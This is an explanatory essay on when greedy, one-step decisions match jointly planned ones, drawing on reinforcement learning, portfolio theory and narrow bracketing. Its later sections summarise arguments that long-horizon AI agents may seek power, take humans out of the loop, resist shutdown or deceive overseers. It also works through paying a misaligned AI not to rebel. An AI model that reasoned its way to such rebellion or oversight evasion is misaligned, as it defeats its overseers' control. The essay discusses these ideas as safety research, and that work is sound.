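# When local greedy decisions approximate global optimization in AI agents

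## What it means to decide locally, and what it is compared with

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its situation and chooses actions to pursue an objective. Most useful work takes many actions, and early ones often change what is possible later. For example, an agent can't spend the same money twice, and a robot that drains its battery can't finish its round. An agent can plan all its actions together by comparing the total results of complete sequences, or it can decide locally by choosing whatever looks best at the current step or in the current task. Computer scientists call a rule for deciding locally "greedy".

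With perfect knowledge and unlimited computing power, planning all the actions together can never do worse than choosing them greedily, because the greedy sequence is one of those compared. But there can be too many sequences to compare. Ten possible actions at each of twenty steps make 10^20 sequences, while a greedy rule needs only 200 evaluations, ten at each step. It is therefore useful to know when greedy choices give the same result as joint planning, or nearly the same. Investment theory, scheduling and combinatorial optimisation each offer partial answers. The question also matters to people who worry about advanced AI, because several of their worries concern systems that plan far ahead.

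### Sequential decisions

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto (2018) illustrate it with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. At each step the robot is in a state (battery high or battery low) and picks an action (search for cans, wait for people to bring some, or go back to the charger). It then receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. The reward is the number of cans collected, or −3 if the battery dies and someone has to rescue the robot. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. This is the Markov property, and it requires the description of each state to include everything about the past that still matters for the future.

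A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, or a probability for each action. To compare policies, theorists add up rewards, usually with a discount on later ones:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives on the tenth step counts for about 39% as much as the same reward on the first step. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic".

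The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the total discounted reward to expect from there if the agent goes on following that policy. For the best possible policy, the value function $v_*$ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

$$v_*(s) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma\, v_*(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\right]$$

Under this equation, a state's value is the highest available sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. The equation relates each state only to its immediate successors, yet when it holds at every state, the values correctly account for all future rewards. *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, a LessWrong essay, compares this to a stored table of Fibonacci numbers. If the first two entries are right and every later entry is the sum of the two before it, then the hundredth entry is also right, even though each check involves only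 neighbouring entries.

The joint optimum is the best total result obtainable when all decisions are chosen together. When outcomes depend on chance, the planner must choose a policy, which specifies an action for every possible state, because a fixed list of actions can't react to events such as a flat battery. A greedy policy picks the action that scores highest now, without searching over later decisions.

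The robot example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a search brings in 2 cans on average and waiting brings in 1. A search on a high battery leaves it low half the time, and a search on a low battery drains it completely half the time, with a penalty of 3. With a high battery, the myopic robot searches, because 2 is more than 1. With a low battery, searching is worth half of 2 minus half of 3, which is −0.5, while waiting is worth 1 and recharging is worth 0, so the robot waits. Waiting leaves the battery low, so the robot waits on every later step too, collecting one can per step. A robot that recharges whenever its battery is low gets two searches out of each charge on average, so it collects an average of four cans every three steps, and no other policy does better in the long run. Recharging brings in nothing on the step when the robot does it, so a myopic robot will never recharge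 as long as waiting brings in anything.

### Two ways to repair a short-sighted choice

In a smaller example, action A yields a reward of 3 now and 0 later, and action B yields 1 now and 10 later. The myopic agent takes A and ends with 3, while the joint optimum is 11, from B. The table shows which action is chosen under several ways of scoring them.

| How the agent scores an action | Score of A | Score of B | Choice | Total received |
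|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward now only (γ = 0) | 3 | 1 | A | 3 |
| Both steps, γ = 0.1 | 3 | 2 | A | 3 |
| Both steps, γ = 0.5 | 3 | 6 | B | 11 |
| Both steps, no discount | 3 | 11 | B | 11 |
| Reward now plus value of the next state | 3 | 11 | B | 11 |

The obvious fix is to lengthen the horizon, the number of steps ahead whose consequences count in the choice. Here B then wins even with heavy discounting, because 1 + 10γ exceeds 3 for any discount factor γ above 0.2. But the horizon has to include the step on which the larger reward arrives. If the 10 arrived on the sixth step, an agent looking two steps ahead would still compare 3 with 1 and choose A.

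In the last row, the agent still looks one step ahead, but it maximises the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. That value is 0 after A and 10 after B, so the agent chooses correctly without considering any later decision. Even very inaccurate estimates of these values can lead to the right choice. If the agent estimates A's next state at 0, any estimate above 2 for B's next state is enough.

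Calculating $v_*$ exactly requires accurate knowledge of the environment, enough computing power, and states that have the Markov property. Sutton and Barto consider this combination rare in practice. Backgammon, their example, has about 10^20 states, and they estimate that solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the time. Agents therefore use approximate values in practice, which they learn from experience or take from an outside judge.

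The myopic agent chose correctly by its own objective, because at γ = 0, A is worth 3 and B is worth 1. The missing 8 is a loss to anyone who cares about the total. Any comparison with the joint optimum therefore has to fix the objective first. For AI agents, the natural choice is what the designers or users want, which may differ from what the agent maximises.

### Three meanings of "local"

The word "local" covers at least three different restrictions, and writers often switch between them without saying so. LessWrong's topic page *Myopia* describes the extreme case first as an agent that considers only immediate rewards, and then as one that optimises only for the current query or task. These agents differ because a task can last a month, and an agent that optimises only for that task might plan every day of it.

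Locality can mean a short horizon, where the agent ignores later consequences. *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), a LessWrong post, calls an agent whose discount rate is zero "time-limited myopic" and treats this as one member of a broader class. A short horizon does no harm when actions affect only the immediate reward, because maximising each reward separately then maximises the sum. Otherwise, the agent can cut itself off from later rewards, as the can-collecting robot does.

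Deciding locally can also mean having a narrow scope, where the agent considers one task at a time, however far ahead it looks within that task. Suppose a workshop has eight hours and two repair jobs. For each job, a thorough method takes six hours and earns 10, while a quick method takes three hours and earns 8. If the workshop considers each job alone, it chooses the thorough method. The first job then leaves two hours, which is too little time for the second, and the workshop earns 10. Doing both jobs quickly earns 16. Planning each job in more detail would not have helped, because the jobs compete for the same hours. A dispatcher who reassigns a whole fleet of vans every morning, looking only at that day's deliveries, has the reverse combination of a wide scope and a short horizon.

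Finally, an agent can choose locally using scores that already account for future rewards. In Sutton and Barto's five-by-five grid example, one special square gives a reward of 10 and another gives 5, while ordinary moves give nothing. An agent in the bottom left corner that looks only at immediate rewards has no reason to prefer one ordinary move to another. At γ = 0.9, the optimal values going up the left-hand column are 14.4, 16.0, 17.8, 19.8 and 22.0, and the square that gives 10 has a value of 24.4. An agent that always steps to the neighbour with the highest value goes straight to that square. Its greedy choices are optimal over the long run because each value takes all later rewards into account.

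The foresight in a score can come from outside the agent. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that optimises one step at a time but adds to the reward an overseer's estimate of how much the action improved future prospects. In the small example above, the agent would choose B because the overseer had approved of it.

Results about one of these restrictions do not carry over to the others. The proof that a policy is optimal if it is greedy with respect to $v_*$ does not show that maximising immediate reward is optimal; the two policies choose differently even between A and B. A firm that loses little by managing its projects separately may still need long plans within each project. The distinction also matters for safety, because an agent that looks one step ahead using a score that accounts for long-term consequences can behave exactly like a long-range planner, including in the ways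 that worry people.

### Measuring what a local rule loses

Researchers report the gap to the joint optimum in a few standard forms, which answer different questions.

An approximation ratio is the fraction of the joint optimum that a method is guaranteed to obtain on every problem in a stated class. In the example, the myopic agent gets 3 out of 11, or 27%, but a guarantee has to cover every value the later payoff might take. If B yields M later instead of 10, the agent's share is 3/(1 + M), which approaches zero as M grows. The myopic rule therefore has no positive ratio when the problems are unrestricted, and any useful guarantee has to exclude later payoffs that can grow without limit.

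Where a positive ratio exists, it is a lower bound, and typical performance may be far above it. Ratios also depend on where zero is set on the reward scale. Adding 100 to the total reward of every option raises the agent's share of the optimum from 3/11 to 103/111, about 93%, even though it makes the same bad choice.

Regret is the total reward lost compared with a stated benchmark. Against the joint optimum, the regret here is 8, with or without the bonus of 100. The can-collecting robot's regret grows by a third of a can per step, reaching about 100 cans after 300 steps. Many results on learning algorithms measure regret against something weaker than the joint optimum, such as the best single action repeated throughout. By that measure, a robot stuck waiting has no long-run regret, because always waiting brings in 1 can per step in the long run and always searching brings in 0.75. It still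 collects a quarter less than it would under the joint optimum.

A method is asymptotically optimal if its loss, as a share of the joint optimum, shrinks to zero as the problem grows in a specified way, with more steps or more tasks. The total loss may still grow. For example, if the optimum earns 1 per step and a method loses √T over T steps, the method loses 10 out of 100 and 1,000 out of a million, so the share falls from 10% to 0.1%. Asymptotic optimality does not limit the loss on a problem of any particular size. It also does not rule out one-off disasters, because a single accident that loses 1,000 cans has a negligible effect on the average if the robot runs for long enough. That may be acceptable for a warehouse, but it makes asymptotic optimality a poor standard where a single irreversible mistake is the main concern.

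### The safety question

Gaining resources, staying switched on and misleading an overseer often resemble action B, because the agent gives something up now for a later gain. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that an advanced system whose objective is to maximise a reward that people may withhold has a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop when it can. They extend the argument to long-term planning agents in general, doubt that testing would expose the tendency in a sufficiently capable one, and would bar developers from building such agents. Shutdown is the plainest case. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) sets out the argument that an agent can achieve very few goals when it is off, so staying on is useful for a wide range of them. Researchers dispute how much follows from this. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*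 (2019) offers theorems in support of the argument, while Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that the usefulness of power does not show that agents would pursue it to the point of catastrophe.

An agent that gives no weight to later consequences has no reason to give up reward now for reward later. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes deception as this kind of trade, though it also lists ways a myopic agent might deceive anyway. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that greedier policies might still tend to gather short-term power. Even if short-sighted agents are safer, people will want results that take time. *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives the example of a company that wants to be as profitable as possible in a year. Developers therefore have a strong reason to build long-range planners for the kinds of work where agents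 perform much worse without planning.

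## Investing one period at a time

Portfolio theory contains a rare case in which a greedy policy gives exactly the joint optimum even though every decision affects all later ones. An investor who loses half her money this year has half as much to invest in each later year. But economists found, mostly in the 1960s and 1970s, that an investor with certain preferences can choose each year's investments as if that year were her last and do just as well as if she had planned all the years together.

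In *A General Investment Model*, Ferguson and Gilstein (1985) consider an investor who divides her wealth between a bank account and some risky investments at the start of each of a fixed number of periods. She sees the results of each period before choosing again. She wants the highest expected utility of her final wealth, where a utility function gives the value she places on each amount of money. If the function flattens as wealth rises, she dislikes risk, because a loss lowers her utility more than an equal gain raises it. The myopic rule is to choose, in each period, the investments with the highest expected utility of wealth at the end of that period. Ferguson and Gilstein assume that she knows the relevant probabilities and that her purchases don't affect future returns.

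### Why logarithmic utility splits the problem

Let $c_t$ be the fractions of wealth that the investor puts into each investment in period t, and let $R_t(c_t)$ be the factor by which her wealth then grows. Her final wealth is a product of these factors, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log W_n = \log W_0 + \log R_1(c_1) + \log R_2(c_2) + \dots + \log R_n(c_n)$$

Each decision appears in only one term of the sum, so an investor whose utility is the logarithm of final wealth maximises the expected total by maximising the expected value of each term when she reaches it, using everything she knows at that point. A bad year lowers the total by the same amount whatever she does afterwards, so it gives her no reason to change the fractions she invests.

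The best-known application is a betting system that John Kelly published in 1956. Suppose a coin has a 60% chance of landing in the bettor's favour and pays even money, so a winning stake doubles and a losing stake is gone. If she stakes a fraction f of her wealth, the expected growth in log wealth is

$$g(f) = 0.6 \log(1+f) + 0.4 \log(1-f)$$

The slope of this function is 0.6/(1+f) − 0.4/(1−f), which is zero at f = 0.2, so she should stake 20% of her wealth. Her expected log growth is then about 0.020 per bet. For a winning chance p above one half, the same calculation gives a stake of 2p − 1. If she stakes 20% and wins 60 of 100 bets, the median result, she ends with 7.5 times her starting wealth. At a stake of 40%, the same 60 wins and 40 losses would leave her with 78% of her starting wealth.

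The number of bets still to come appears nowhere in this calculation.

### Which preferences and which markets

Logarithmic utility belongs to the family of power utilities, $W^\gamma/\gamma$ with γ below 1, as the limiting case when γ approaches zero. Lower values of γ mean more risk aversion. An investor with any utility in this family has constant relative risk aversion, so if she would accept a gamble over a tenth of her wealth when poor, she would accept the same gamble over a tenth of it when rich.

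With power utility, the investor optimises the expected value of a product of terms $R_t(c_t)^\gamma$. If the terms are independent, this equals the product of their expected values, so the investor can optimise each term separately. If they are dependent, the two are generally not equal. Logarithmic utility doesn't require independence because it turns the product into a sum, and the expected value of a sum always equals the sum of the expected values.

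Jan Mossin showed in 1968 that, when returns are independent over time, only logarithmic and power utilities make the myopic rule optimal. *The Myopic Property in Decision Models* generalises this result and proves that only logarithmic utility keeps the rule optimal when returns are serially correlated, meaning one period's return helps predict the next. Hakansson's *On Optimal Myopic Portfolio Policies, With and Without Serial Correlation of Yields* (1971, reprinted 2011) covers both cases, along with borrowing and solvency. These results concern investments with constant returns to scale, where doubling the stake doubles the gain or loss.

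Power utility requires slightly less than full independence. In one of Ferguson and Gilstein's examples, someone draws a new winning probability at random every day and tells the bettor before she bets. The myopic rule is still optimal for every power utility, because today's result is unrelated to tomorrow's probability. Their theorem requires that, given the publicly known history of the world, returns in different periods are independent and the next piece of news is independent of past and present returns. Logarithmic utility requires neither condition, but the investor has to update her probabilities as news arrives, or she will lose growth.

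Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, derived the corresponding rule for an investor who can trade continuously between a safe asset with return r and a risky one with expected return α and variance σ². The share of wealth to hold in the risky asset is

$$w^* = \frac{\alpha - r}{\sigma^2 (1-\gamma)}$$

This share does not depend on her wealth or the time left. If the risky asset returns an average of four percentage points a year more than the safe one, with an annual standard deviation of 20%, a log investor holds only the risky asset. An investor with γ = −3 holds a quarter of her wealth in it, whether she is investing for one year or for forty. Merton traces the constant share to the assumptions of constant relative risk aversion and price changes that are independent over time. Paul Samuelson proved the discrete-time counterpart in a companion paper the same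 year.

### Growth and Samuelson's objection

Supporters of Kelly's system also recommend it to people with other preferences because of its long-run performance. If a rival starts with the same wealth as a Kelly bettor and stakes any fraction f of it on the 60% coin, the ratio of her wealth to the Kelly bettor's is (1+f)/1.2 after a win and (1−f)/0.8 after a loss. The expected ratio is therefore ½(1+f) + ½(1−f) = 1, and it stays at 1 however many bets they make. Because the ratio can't be negative and averages 1, no rival has more than a 1% chance of finishing with at least 100 times the Kelly bettor's wealth.

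Paul Algoet and Thomas Cover proved a very general version of this in 1988. An investor who maximises the expected log return at each step, given current information, will with probability one achieve a long-run growth rate at least as high as that of any other strategy that doesn't use future information. The one-period rule is therefore asymptotically optimal for the growth rate. The result holds however returns depend on the past, but it assumes no trading costs.

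Samuelson objected that maximising growth differs from maximising expected utility unless utility is logarithmic. The table applies Ferguson and Gilstein's formula for the optimal stake to the 60% coin.

| Utility of wealth W | Optimal stake | Median wealth after 100 bets, starting from 1 | Mean wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/W | 10% | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| log W | 20% | 7.5 | 50 |
| √W | 38% | 1.1 | 1,650 |
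| W | 100% | 0 | 83 million |

The bettor with square-root utility will almost certainly fall behind the Kelly bettor if both keep betting long enough. But her rare successes are enormous, and her utility function gives them enough weight to make up for falling behind in most cases. For her, 100 bets at her own stake are worth as much as a guaranteed 50 times her starting wealth, while 100 bets at the Kelly stake are worth a guaranteed 20 times. The gap grows with more bets, and after 200 the figures are about 2,550 and 390.

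Samuelson was right about this, and the theorem on long-run growth doesn't contradict him. It concerns the probability of being ahead, whereas expected utility also depends on how far ahead or behind the investor ends up. An investor who cares only about the long-run growth rate has good reason to use the Kelly stake, but one with other preferences would give up something she values by using it. The objection doesn't affect the myopic theorems, since every bettor in the table can choose her stake one flip at a time. The bettors choose different stakes because they have different objectives.

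### How one period comes to affect another

The simplest way to break the result is to hide the coin's bias. In another of Ferguson and Gilstein's examples, the bettor starts out thinking that every winning probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and learns from the flips. Suppose she has square-root utility and two bets left. Her current estimate of the winning chance is one half, so the myopic rule tells her to stake nothing. If she wins, however, her estimate rises to two thirds, and the last bet will then raise her expected utility by 5.4%. If she loses, she will skip the last bet. Money is therefore slightly more useful to her after a win, and she should choose the stake c that maximises

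$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.054 \sqrt{1+c} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1-c}$$

She should bet 5.3% of her wealth. With 14 bets left, she should bet 97.3%, and if she loses, she should bet 11.7% of what remains, even though she now thinks the odds are two to one against her. She wants to be rich if the coin turns out to be very good, because she could then multiply her money many times. She doesn't bet to gain information, since she would see the flips either way.

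A bettor with utility −1/W, who is more cautious than the log bettor, stakes less when she has more bets left. If she estimates the chance of winning at two thirds after little evidence, she stakes 17% of her wealth when this is her only bet and 1.4% when 18 more remain. With many bets left, a good coin would make her rich anyway, so she protects herself against a bad one. For the log bettor, the motive to profit from a good coin and the motive to protect against a bad one cancel, so at the same estimate she stakes a third of her wealth however many bets remain.

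Economists call the resulting portfolio adjustment "hedging demand", an idea Merton developed in 1973. An investor who is more cautious than the log investor will pay for assets that do well when future opportunities get worse. Long-term bonds are the usual example because their prices rise when interest rates fall, which partly compensates her for the lower interest she will earn later. *Indefinite Stochastic LQ Optimal Control for Jump-Diffusion Systems with Random Coefficients* (2026) contains an extreme case, in which the risky asset has no expected return above the safe rate. An investor would therefore hold none of it if market conditions were predictable, but when they vary at random, she trades it purely as a hedge.

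The hedge can be much smaller than the myopic part of the portfolio. *Asymmetric Nonlinear Return Extrapolation and Optimal Portfolio Choice under Stochastic Volatility* (2026) separates the two numerically. In its results, the hedge against changes in volatility is small throughout, but a hedge against changes in investor sentiment reduces the myopic rule's aggressive positions.

Trading costs also connect periods. When trading is free, the investor can move to any portfolio, so it doesn't matter which one she held yesterday. *Performance Bounds and Suboptimal Policies for Multi-Period Investment* (Boyd, Mueller and colleagues, 2014) shows that a problem with independent returns and no trading costs breaks up into single-period problems, which a computer can solve in parallel. With costs, the growth factor in each period depends on both the old portfolio and the new one. Every choice then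 appears in two terms of the sum, so even logarithmic utility no longer separates the periods.

Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen (2013), in *Dynamic Trading with Predictable Returns and Transaction Costs*, solved a version of this problem exactly. They assume that costs rise with the square of the amount traded and in proportion to the risk of the assets, and that several signals predict returns, some fading faster than others. Let $M_t$ be the portfolio the investor would hold if trading were free. Each period she should move a fixed fraction of the way from her current portfolio towards an "aim portfolio":

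$$\text{aim}_t = z\, M_t + (1-z)\, \mathbb{E}_t[\text{aim}_{t+1}]$$

The weight z lies between 0 and 1 and falls as trading becomes more expensive. Suppose z is one half and each of two signals would justify holding 100 shares today. One signal will be gone tomorrow, and the other will halve every day. The aim is 50 shares for the short-lived signal and about 67 (50 + 12.5 + 3.1 + ...) for the persistent one. A one-period rule treats the two signals alike, even if it deducts today's trading costs, because they predict the same return today.

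Fixed claims on wealth, such as a bill for a set sum, also break the separation, whereas a ban on borrowing does not, because it limits the fraction invested equally at every level of wealth. Suppose a bettor has 100, can make two bets on the 60% coin, and must then pay a bill of 90. If she ignores the bill and stakes 20 on the first bet, a loss leaves her with 80. Staking 20% again would then bring her to 96 if she won, but leave her unable to pay if she lost. If her utility is the logarithm of what remains after the bill, she should set 90 aside and apply the Kelly rule to the other 10, which means staking 2. She can still choose one bet at a time, but setting the reserve requires looking ahead to the bill. Future wages complicate the problem similarly, because they add a sum that doesn't grow or shrink with current wealth. Merton (1971) extended the theory to include them.

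In Merton's 1969 model, an investor with power utility who spends along the way can choose her portfolio without reference to her spending plans. She can't choose her spending myopically, though, because someone who cared only about the present would spend everything at once. If she has log utility, values all years equally and plans to leave nothing behind, she should spend at a yearly rate equal to her wealth divided by the years remaining, which is a twentieth of her wealth with twenty years left and a tenth with ten. Her portfolio can also depend on her age if she values a bequest according to a utility function outside the power family.

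### How much a one-period rule loses

*On the Effect of Alpha Decay and Transaction Costs* (Ma and Smith, 2025) offers the cleanest comparison because both of its trading rules account for the current trading cost. The trader always bets on either a rise or a fall in a single asset. The price change depends on today's signal and yesterday's, and switching sides costs 0.5. The one-period rule switches whenever the immediate gain exceeds that cost. The optimal rule also accounts for the effect of today's signal on tomorrow's price change.

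| Weight on today's signal | Weight on yesterday's signal | Net reward, optimal rule | Net reward, one-period rule | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.889 | 0.100 | 0.507 | 0.507 | 0% |
| 0.843 | 0.300 | 0.537 | 0.536 | 0.2% |
| 0.660 | 0.600 | 0.562 | 0.558 | 0.7% |
| 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.556 | 0.546 | 1.8% |
| 0.200 | 0.872 | 0.536 | 0.523 | 2.4% |

Ma and Smith call the improvement substantial once the weight on yesterday's signal exceeds a quarter of the weight on today's. Their figures hardly support this, since the second row is already past that point and the gain there is 0.001. When yesterday's signal matters little, the optimal rule switches slightly more often than the one-period rule and still earns as much or more after costs, so it doesn't simply trade less.

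Computing the optimal policy is usually impossible in realistic problems with many assets. *Evaluating Portfolio Policies* (Haugh, Kogan and Wang, 2003) presents a method for judging a policy without knowing the optimum. Boyd and colleagues similarly calculate an upper bound on the performance of any policy and measure how close practical policies come to it. Their test problems have 30 assets and 100 trading steps, with charges for trading, short-selling and risk. One of their policies looks a single step ahead, using an estimated value function. Another plans every remaining trade as if all future returns would equal their averages, makes the first trade, and then plans again. The table gives average profit after all charges, including the charge for risk.

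| Restriction on the portfolio | Ceiling | One step plus value estimate | Repeated full planning | Ignoring trading costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 132.6 | 131.9 | 130.6 | −2.1 million |
| No short-selling | 41.3 | 41.0 | 40.6 | −864.5 |
| Limited borrowing | 87.5 | 85.6 | 84.7 | −4,525 |
| Neutral between sectors | 121.3 | 118.9 | 117.5 | −2.1 million |

The one-step policy with a value estimate comes within about 2% of the ceiling in every case and slightly outperforms full planning. The policy in the last column would be optimal if trading were free, but with trading costs it does far worse than never trading. Its failure is weak evidence against short horizons, because it ignores even immediate trading costs, which Ma and Smith's one-period rule takes into account.

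Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen found a larger benefit from planning when they tested their strategy on commodity futures, using returns over the past five days, twelve months and five years as signals. After costs, its Sharpe ratio, which measures excess return per unit of volatility, was about 20% higher than that of the best strategy that optimised one period at a time. This isn't directly comparable with the 2.4% loss of net reward in Ma and Smith, but Ma and Smith's trader has much less to plan, with one asset and a signal that lasts two periods. When several signals fade at very different speeds, a one-period rule repeatedly makes the mistake in the 100-share example.

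Some comparisons mix the benefit of planning with the benefit of better information. *Multi-Period Trading via Convex Optimization* (2017) reports back-tests in which a two-day planner substantially outperforms a one-day planner, mostly because it also receives tomorrow's return forecast. The forecasts are simulated from the returns that actually occurred, so no real trader could have had them. *Dynamic Factor Models with Forward-Looking Views* (2025) contains a better-controlled test, in which a myopic policy and a long-horizon policy use the same forecasts and rebalance equally often. The long-horizon policy gives a higher return at every level of risk, even when only the myopic policy has the forecasts.

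For bonds, *Multiperiod bond portfolio optimization with transaction costs using a Markov Decision process* (2026) compares dynamic programming with a static portfolio that balances average return against variance. Over six months, the dynamic policy earns 0.7 to 4.0 percentage points more on average. Its advantage is largest when trading is cheap, which suggests that much of it comes from responding to changes in yields, and not only from planning around costs. In several settings, however, the dynamic policy leaves less wealth than the static portfolio in the worst 5% of cases, so a sufficiently cautious investor might prefer the static portfolio.

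## Separate choices and dominated combinations

The investors in the last section chose one period at a time, but in each period they knew their total wealth and picked their whole portfolio together. People often decide more narrowly than that, judging each choice as if it were the only one they had to make. Economists call this narrow bracketing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration of its cost in 1981, and Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated it with these payoffs:

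- Choose between A, a sure gain of £2.40, and B, a 25% chance of gaining £10.
- Choose between C, a sure loss of £7.50, and D, a 75% chance of losing £10.

Participants saw both choices on the same page and knew that both would count towards their payment. In the original study, 60% of people chose A and D when the stakes were small and real, and 73% did so when they were large and hypothetical. Each choice is reasonable by itself for someone who is cautious about gains but will gamble to avoid a loss. The totals look worse:

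| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | gain £2.40 | lose £7.60 |
| B and C | gain £2.50 | lose £7.50 |

Choosing B and C gives the same odds as choosing A and D, but leaves the chooser 10p better off in either case. Anyone who prefers more money to less should therefore choose B and C, whatever their attitude to risk. A and D is a dominated combination, meaning it is worse by the chooser's own standards than another combination she could have chosen.

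In Rabin and Weizsäcker's laboratory in London, 28% of the 53 participants who played for real money chose A and D. So did 34% of those who received only a flat fee, and 54% of those who imagined stakes a hundred times larger. Nobody picked A and D in another group, which chose directly among the four possible totals. People evidently recognised the mistake when they saw the combined outcomes.

Rabin and Weizsäcker also surveyed a representative sample of Americans about four such pairs of choices, with hypothetical stakes of hundreds or thousands of dollars. The dominated combination was the most popular answer in all four, with average rates of 66%, 50%, 50% and 40%. Showing people the totals cut the rate from 66% to 6% in one pair and from 40% to 3% in another. In a third pair, 29% still chose the dominated total, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation. They estimate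 that 89% of decisions were narrowly bracketed, using a statistical model that assumes everyone has the same preferences. A simpler calculation without that assumption compares two groups who faced identical options, grouped in different ways. By this calculation, people who looked at the totals could account for at most a third of the answers.

### How a change in risk attitude costs money

Tversky and Kahneman's example relies on people being cautious in one choice and risk-seeking in the other. Rabin and Weizsäcker proved that a much smaller inconsistency is enough to produce a dominated combination. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the agent values equally, and its risk premium is its average payoff minus its certainty equivalent. If adding a fixed sum to every outcome of some gamble changes the agent's risk premium, then there is a pair of independent choices,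 each between a gamble and a sure payment, in which the agent will pick a dominated combination if she brackets narrowly. Her loss can be arbitrarily close to the change in the premium.

For example, take a bettor with logarithmic utility and $100. She values an even chance of $0 or $100 at $41.42, so her risk premium is $8.58. If both outcomes are $900 higher, she values the gamble at $948.81 and her premium falls to $1.19, because she will be much richer either way. Now offer her these two choices:

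- $42 for sure, or an even chance of $0 or $100.
- $948 for sure, or an even chance of $900 or $1,000.

She takes the $42 and the second gamble, which gives her an even chance of $942 or $1,042. The opposite choices would have given her an even chance of $948 or $1,048. She ends up $6 worse off because she paid $8 on average to avoid a risk in one choice but refused to pay $2 to avoid an identical risk in the other.

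Logarithmic utility was the most favourable case for investing one period at a time, but that result concerned investments whose gains and losses grow in proportion to wealth, and the sums here are fixed. Making the choices in sequence would not help her either, because with $142 after the first choice, she would still prefer the second gamble to $948.

The proof assumes that the agent prefers more money to less, can compare any two gambles, and has a certainty equivalent for each, but not that she maximises expected utility. She is safe from such pairs only if her risk premium for a gamble stays the same when all its outcomes change by the same amount. Among people who maximise expected utility, only those with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) meet this condition, including risk-neutral people, whose premium is always zero. Rabin and Weizsäcker also showed that even a slight tendency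 to bracket narrowly can lead to dominated choices. An agent without CARA preferences who gives 99% of the weight to her total and 1% to each choice by itself will still pick a dominated combination in some pair.

The possible loss depends on how far her preferences are from CARA. Rabin and Weizsäcker measure the gap, in money, between her utility function and the closest CARA function, and prove that some pair of choices will cost her at least nearly that much. For the preferences they estimated from their survey, over outcomes from a loss of $1,550 to a gain of $2,500, the figure is $183.40, which a clever adversary could extract with a single pair of choices. Rabin and Weizsäcker did not measure how often such pairs arise in ordinary life, so the result doesn't show that narrow bracketing is usually expensive. It also doesn't cover every loss, since a narrow bracketer can choose a combination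 she likes less than another without choosing a dominated one.

### Why constant absolute risk aversion escapes

An agent with CARA preferences has a utility function of the form u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is wealth and a higher α means more risk aversion. Suppose she has wealth w and takes on two independent gambles, X and Y. Her expected utility is

$$\mathbb{E}[u(w+X+Y)] = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}\;\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\alpha X}\right]\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\alpha Y}\right]$$

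The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and independence allows her to take the expected value of each factor separately. All the factors are positive, so she does best by minimizing each expected value, and she can do this for X without knowing anything about Y. Her wealth multiplies everything by the same number, so it never affects her choice. The certainty equivalent of the two gambles together is the sum of their separate certainty equivalents. Exponential utility therefore separates sums of payoffs much as logarithmic utility separates products of growth factors.

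With α = 0.01 per dollar, she values an even chance of $0 or $100 at $38, and an even chance of $900 or $1,000 at $938. Given the bettor's two choices, she takes the sure payment in each, as she would if she considered the choices together.

Choosing separately can fail when gambles are correlated. Suppose one bet pays $100 if a coin lands heads and costs $80 if it lands tails, and a second bet on the same flip does the reverse. An agent who values each bet by itself at −$26 turns both down, although together they would have earned her $20 for certain. If the bets had been on different coins, the pair would have been worth −$52 to her and she would have been right to refuse. Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that for any narrow bracketer who is not risk-neutral, there is a series of choices between correlated gambles that leads to a dominated combination. A risk-neutral agent avoids this problem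 because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not the gambles are correlated.

CARA also doesn't help when choices compete for the same resources. The owner of the workshop with eight hours and two repair jobs still has to consider both jobs together, whatever their attitude to risk.

### Paying an AI to cooperate

CARA describes most people poorly, because they become more willing to bet $100 as they get richer. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that it would nonetheless be a good trait to train into AI systems. They consider an AI with goals its developers did not intend. If this AI were risk-neutral and thought it had an even chance of seizing control of everything, people would have to offer it more than half of everything to make cooperation attractive. A sufficiently risk-averse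 AI would accept a modest but likely reward.

Their running example is an AI with the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. Suppose it believes that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. It also believes there is only a 51% chance that people would keep a promise to pay it. Since its utility can never exceed 1, rebelling is worth at most 0.5, however large the prize. A promise of x dollars is worth 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x is above 100 × ln 51, or about $393.20. The AI would therefore prefer an offer of $394 to rebelling. If it discounts future payments at 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

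No payment works if the AI thinks that its rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, and hope to pay AIs for honest reports of misalignment and for help with safety research before AIs become that powerful. The AI's level of risk aversion can also be too high or too low. With α = 0.1, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept the $394 offer. With α = 0.000001, it would cooperate only for about $3.94 million.

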